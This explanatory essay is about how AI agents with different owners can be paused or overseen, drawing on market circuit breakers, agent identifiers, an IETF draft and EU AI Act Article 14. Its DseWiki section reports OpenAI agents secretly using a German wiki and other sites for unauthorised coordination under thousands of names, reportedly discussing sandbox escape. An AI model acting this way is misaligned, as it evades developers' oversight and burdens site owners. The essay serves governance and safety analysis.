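The kettle shop's owner can pause all three agents because they belong to the shop. Suppose the supplier also uses an agent to set its prices, and twenty shops buy from the supplier, each through its own ordering agent. The supplier's agent raises the price of a kettle from £20 to £21. Each ordering agent predicts further rises and buys an extra month's stock. The supplier's agent treats these orders as a sign of strong demand and raises the price by another 5%. After ten such rises, a kettle costs £32.58, although no more people want kettles than before.

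Each agent does something its owner might well approve of. A shop's owner sees only that shop's purchases, while the supplier sees all the orders but not the reasons for them. If anyone at the supplier noticed the spiral, the supplier could end it by freezing the price. A single shop could only stop buying, and would then risk running out of kettles or paying more for them later.

### Logs, names and authority

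A trace can connect a purchase to the stock count behind it within the shop, but it usually ends at the message sent to another company. The supplier's log holds other shops' orders and the shop's log holds customers' addresses, so neither company wants to share its log. A shared reference number on each message would let them match their records after an incident without revealing the rest of their logs. It wouldn't help anyone notice the price spiral as it happened, because that would require seeing the orders from all twenty shops together.

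Identifying an agent's owner can also be hard. An agent can often open an account under any name, and its network address may show only which cloud company hosts it.

Knowing who owns an agent doesn't let an outsider stop it. OpenAI's Control Room can stop a job because OpenAI runs the model service that the job depends on, but the shop doesn't run any service that the supplier's agent depends on. The shop probably shouldn't be able to stop the agent anyway. If any customer could halt the pricing agent, so could a competitor, and a false alarm at one shop would stop sales to the other nineteen.

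### The German wiki case

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began using DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents made more than 15,000 edits, Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters article that made the case public. Business Today (2026) describes the moderator's side.

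| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents started posting | Nobody |
| 2 June | The wiki's moderator noticed what looked like spam | The moderator, who deleted pages by hand |
| 16 June | Activity had risen to thousands of edits within a week | The moderator |
| 22 June | The edits stopped | Probably OpenAI |
| Late August | Outside researchers found the edits | The researchers, who wrote a report |
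| 4 September | The report and the Reuters article came out | |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledged the incident | OpenAI, which promised rules for disclosing such cases |

The moderator spent tens of hours working through the pages in the evenings. At one stage the moderator was deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. Cleanup took five weeks after the edits stopped.

Closing the wiki to all edits would presumably have stopped the posting there, and few people would have minded because the site received only two edits a year. But this would have protected only that site. In *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman report that investigators' counts of further affected sites ran as high as 23. Each site had its own owner, who could see only a small part of the activity.

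Only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the activity ended abruptly after visits from addresses linked to the company. The researchers infer that staff had found out and shut the agents down. If so, OpenAI stopped them about three weeks after the moderator first noticed a problem. In its first statement, OpenAI didn't say when it had learned of the activity. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters in September that the company had not been in touch.

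The moderator had little chance of working out whom to contact. The agents used 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). They posted about 18,000 messages, or roughly five per name, so blocking names one at a time would have achieved almost nothing. About half of the names suggested a link to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that 98.5% of the suspected edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service. Many companies rent computers there, so the addresses narrowed the search but did not identify the agents' owner.

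An outsider has a much better chance of stopping one agent with one account. In March 2026 a Wikipedia administrator blocked an agent that had been writing articles without the approval that automated accounts need. Its user page disclosed that it used AI tools, and it answered when editors questioned it, according to International Business Times UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles*. Gizmodo reports that editors still had to try to find out who was running it, and that the operator objected to this.

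Large site owners can investigate agents' activity themselves. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the nonprofit behind Wikipedia investigated OpenAI's agents and found unauthorised edits, none of them published, and millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. It found no sign that agents had used its sites to coordinate. The foundation complained that the cost of such work falls on site owners, many of whom can't afford it. It asked AI companies at least to make their agents easy to identify, which seems a modest request given that thousands of volunteers would otherwise have to monitor OpenAI's agents.

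### How financial markets stop trading

Fast programs with different owners have traded on stock and futures markets for decades, and these markets have the most developed rules for stopping them all at once. The best-known test of such rules was the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

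A large investor's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, mostly to each other. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This trading raised the volume, so the first program sold faster.

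At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds because the next trades could have set off a cascade of further sales. The regulators found that selling pressure eased during the pause and buyers came back. Prices steadied when trading resumed, then began to recover. One event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the exchange was able to intervene without identifying the program that had started the fall or judging whether anyone had done wrong.

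The pause reached every trader because the contract traded on only one exchange. Individual shares traded in many places, each with its own safeguards, and the trouble continued there. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator cancelled those trades afterwards. This rollback across many owners worked because the exchanges had rules for cancelling obviously mistaken trades.

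A market-wide circuit breaker already existed in 2010, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell just over 9%. Regulators later lowered the thresholds and based them on the S&P 500:

| Fall from the previous day's close | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | All US stock exchanges halt for 15 minutes |
| 13% | They halt for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | They close for the rest of the day |

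The 15-minute halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Because everyone knows the thresholds in advance, nobody has to argue during a crisis about whether to halt trading.

### When only the owner knows

Circuit breakers did little to help the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Knight had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that routed its orders. Old code on the eighth kept sending orders without registering that customers' orders had already been filled. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 for customers. It lost over $460 million.

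Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails that referred to the fault. Nobody acted on them, partly because the firm had not designed them as alerts. After trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault to those servers.

Each of Knight's orders was valid, and the market as a whole didn't fall far enough to trigger a halt. Other traders willingly sold the firm shares it didn't want. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest. The kettle order has the same problem, because an order for 55 kettles looks like any other to the supplier. A stop run by outsiders therefore can't replace one run by the owner, because often only the owner can tell that an action is a mistake.

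Open networks of agents lack most of what makes halts possible in markets:

| In a market | What it allows | In an open agent network |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange, or several with a common halt rule | A pause reaches every trader | Agents can carry on at another site |
| Standard orders | Software can count, limit or cancel any firm's orders in the same way | A request can be free text, with effects that depend on who receives it |
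| Registered brokers | The exchange knows which firm sent an order | An agent may choose its own name |
| A public price | Everyone can see when something is wrong | No single number shows trouble |
| A regulator | Somebody can demand records, set the rules and fine firms | Nobody has this authority over all the owners |

Financial markets also lacked some of these tools at first. Regulators took almost five months to publish their full account of the 2010 flash crash, and in 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a shared record of every order.

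Some parts of agent networks resemble an exchange. If all twenty kettle shops rented their model from one company, that company could slow or pause all twenty ordering agents. But it would need a reason to look for the pattern, and customers might not want it reading their orders. It also couldn't control the agents of shops that run a downloadable model on their own machines.

### Identifiers, incident reports and rollback services

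*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes building some of the missing parts. It defines infrastructure as shared technical systems outside the agents that shape how agents interact with each other and with the world. Three of its proposals are directly relevant to intervention: agent identifiers, incident reporting and rollbacks.

An agent identifier distinguishes one running agent from another and can carry further information, such as who is responsible for it. With an identifier, the DseWiki moderator could have known whom to contact on 2 June, before the busiest weeks. The moderator could also have removed every edit from one source together instead of page by page. But OpenAI didn't intend its agents to write to websites, so an identifier that the agents had to add themselves might well have been missing. It would be safer for the company's network equipment to attach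 the identifier to all outgoing traffic.

An operator who wants to stay hidden can leave identifiers off its agents. A site could refuse agents without identifiers, but those agents might then pose as people, and the site would have to check its human visitors too. Identifiers would still be useful in cases like DseWiki, where the agents came from a large company that could have adopted the scheme and that people could have held to account.

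Incident reports would let one owner warn the others about a problem it had discovered, but reporting is currently patchy. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and Nolan gives the deadlines as 15 days, or two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had reported the wiki case, but didn't say when. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the EU code of practice sets no deadline for this kind of event. US law didn't require any disclosure. Later in September, OpenAI published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

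A shared record also has to be accurate. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents uses AI to write its summaries. Its entry *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the case to spring 2024, and a duplicate, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), dates it to May 2023. Someone searching the monitor for incidents from May 2026 could miss the case, or count it twice when tallying entries.

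A rollback service would let people void or undo an agent's actions, much as the exchanges cancelled trades in 2010. A bank could hold agents' payments for an hour and cancel them if the owner reported a fault. Deciding who bears the loss is difficult. If the shop could cancel its kettle order at any time for free, it could order from five suppliers and keep the cheapest order, and the suppliers would pay for the shop's mistakes. Fees and deadlines would discourage this but would also make honest corrections more expensive.

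The Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) helps to show why no single intervention will work for every failure. It distinguishes miscoordination, where agents fail to work together despite having compatible goals, from conflict between agents with different goals and from collusion, where agents cooperate in ways people don't want. Better communication could solve miscoordination, but would make collusion easier. The report also uses the flash crash to show how interacting programs can destabilise a system. The kettle price spiral is a similar case, since the agents are neither colluding nor in conflict, and a short pause in sales might be enough to end it.

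### A draft for network operators

Engineers have begun to describe what a common way to intervene would need. In July, Wu (2026) submitted one such description, *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks*, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The document covers agents that manage telecommunications networks, where one operator may depend on models, software and tools from several companies.

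The document is a working draft of a problem statement, not a standard, and it expires on 7 January 2027 unless somebody renews it. It deliberately postpones choosing a protocol until engineers agree on what the protocol should do. It also leaves the definition of agent identity out of scope, so even a finished version would depend on someone else to solve the moderator's problem.

Wu finds that no standard interface lets an authorised person outside an agent's own software request an intervention and get a guaranteed response. Some frameworks can pause an agent, but only through their own code, and no outside authority can monitor or resolve the pause. The usual alternatives, such as ending a process or cancelling a credential, either stop the agent completely or do nothing, and they don't save its state. Wu wants a range of options that includes redirecting an agent, narrowing what it may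 do, and suspending a task or rolling it back.

The draft also reports that OpenTelemetry, the common format for traces, has no way to mark a step as high-risk, suspended and waiting for a person's approval. If the shop paused its order for review, the supplier's monitor might detect only a lack of activity and flag it as a fault.

With a standard interface, the shop could ask the supplier's system to suspend one order for 20 minutes and receive a confirmation. This would avoid most of the danger of letting outsiders stop each other's agents, because the shop could affect only its own transactions. The interface wouldn't have helped the DseWiki moderator, who had no transaction with OpenAI. Site owners would need a separate right to demand that an agent leave, and a way to prove that they own the site.

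### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act makes a stop function a legal requirement for some systems. Article 14 obliges developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
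- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The requirement for a safe state suits agents well, because stopping one halfway through a payment can itself cause harm. But the article sets no time limit for the halt. It also doesn't mention sub-agents, queued actions or credentials, so a developer could read "the system" narrowly and leave some of them active.

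Article 14's start date depends on the type of high-risk system. For uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure, it was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed amendments in 2026 that moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Article 14 also deals with each system separately. If an employer's hiring agent negotiated with a recruitment company's agent, each company's staff would need a way to stop their own agent, but neither could stop the other's. The article gives site owners no right to halt an agent that damages their site. Article 14 would not have covered the agents on DseWiki anyway, because answering test questions is not a high-risk use and the Act exempts most research and testing before release. Selling kettles is not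 a high-risk use either, so the shop could lawfully run its three agents without a stop button.
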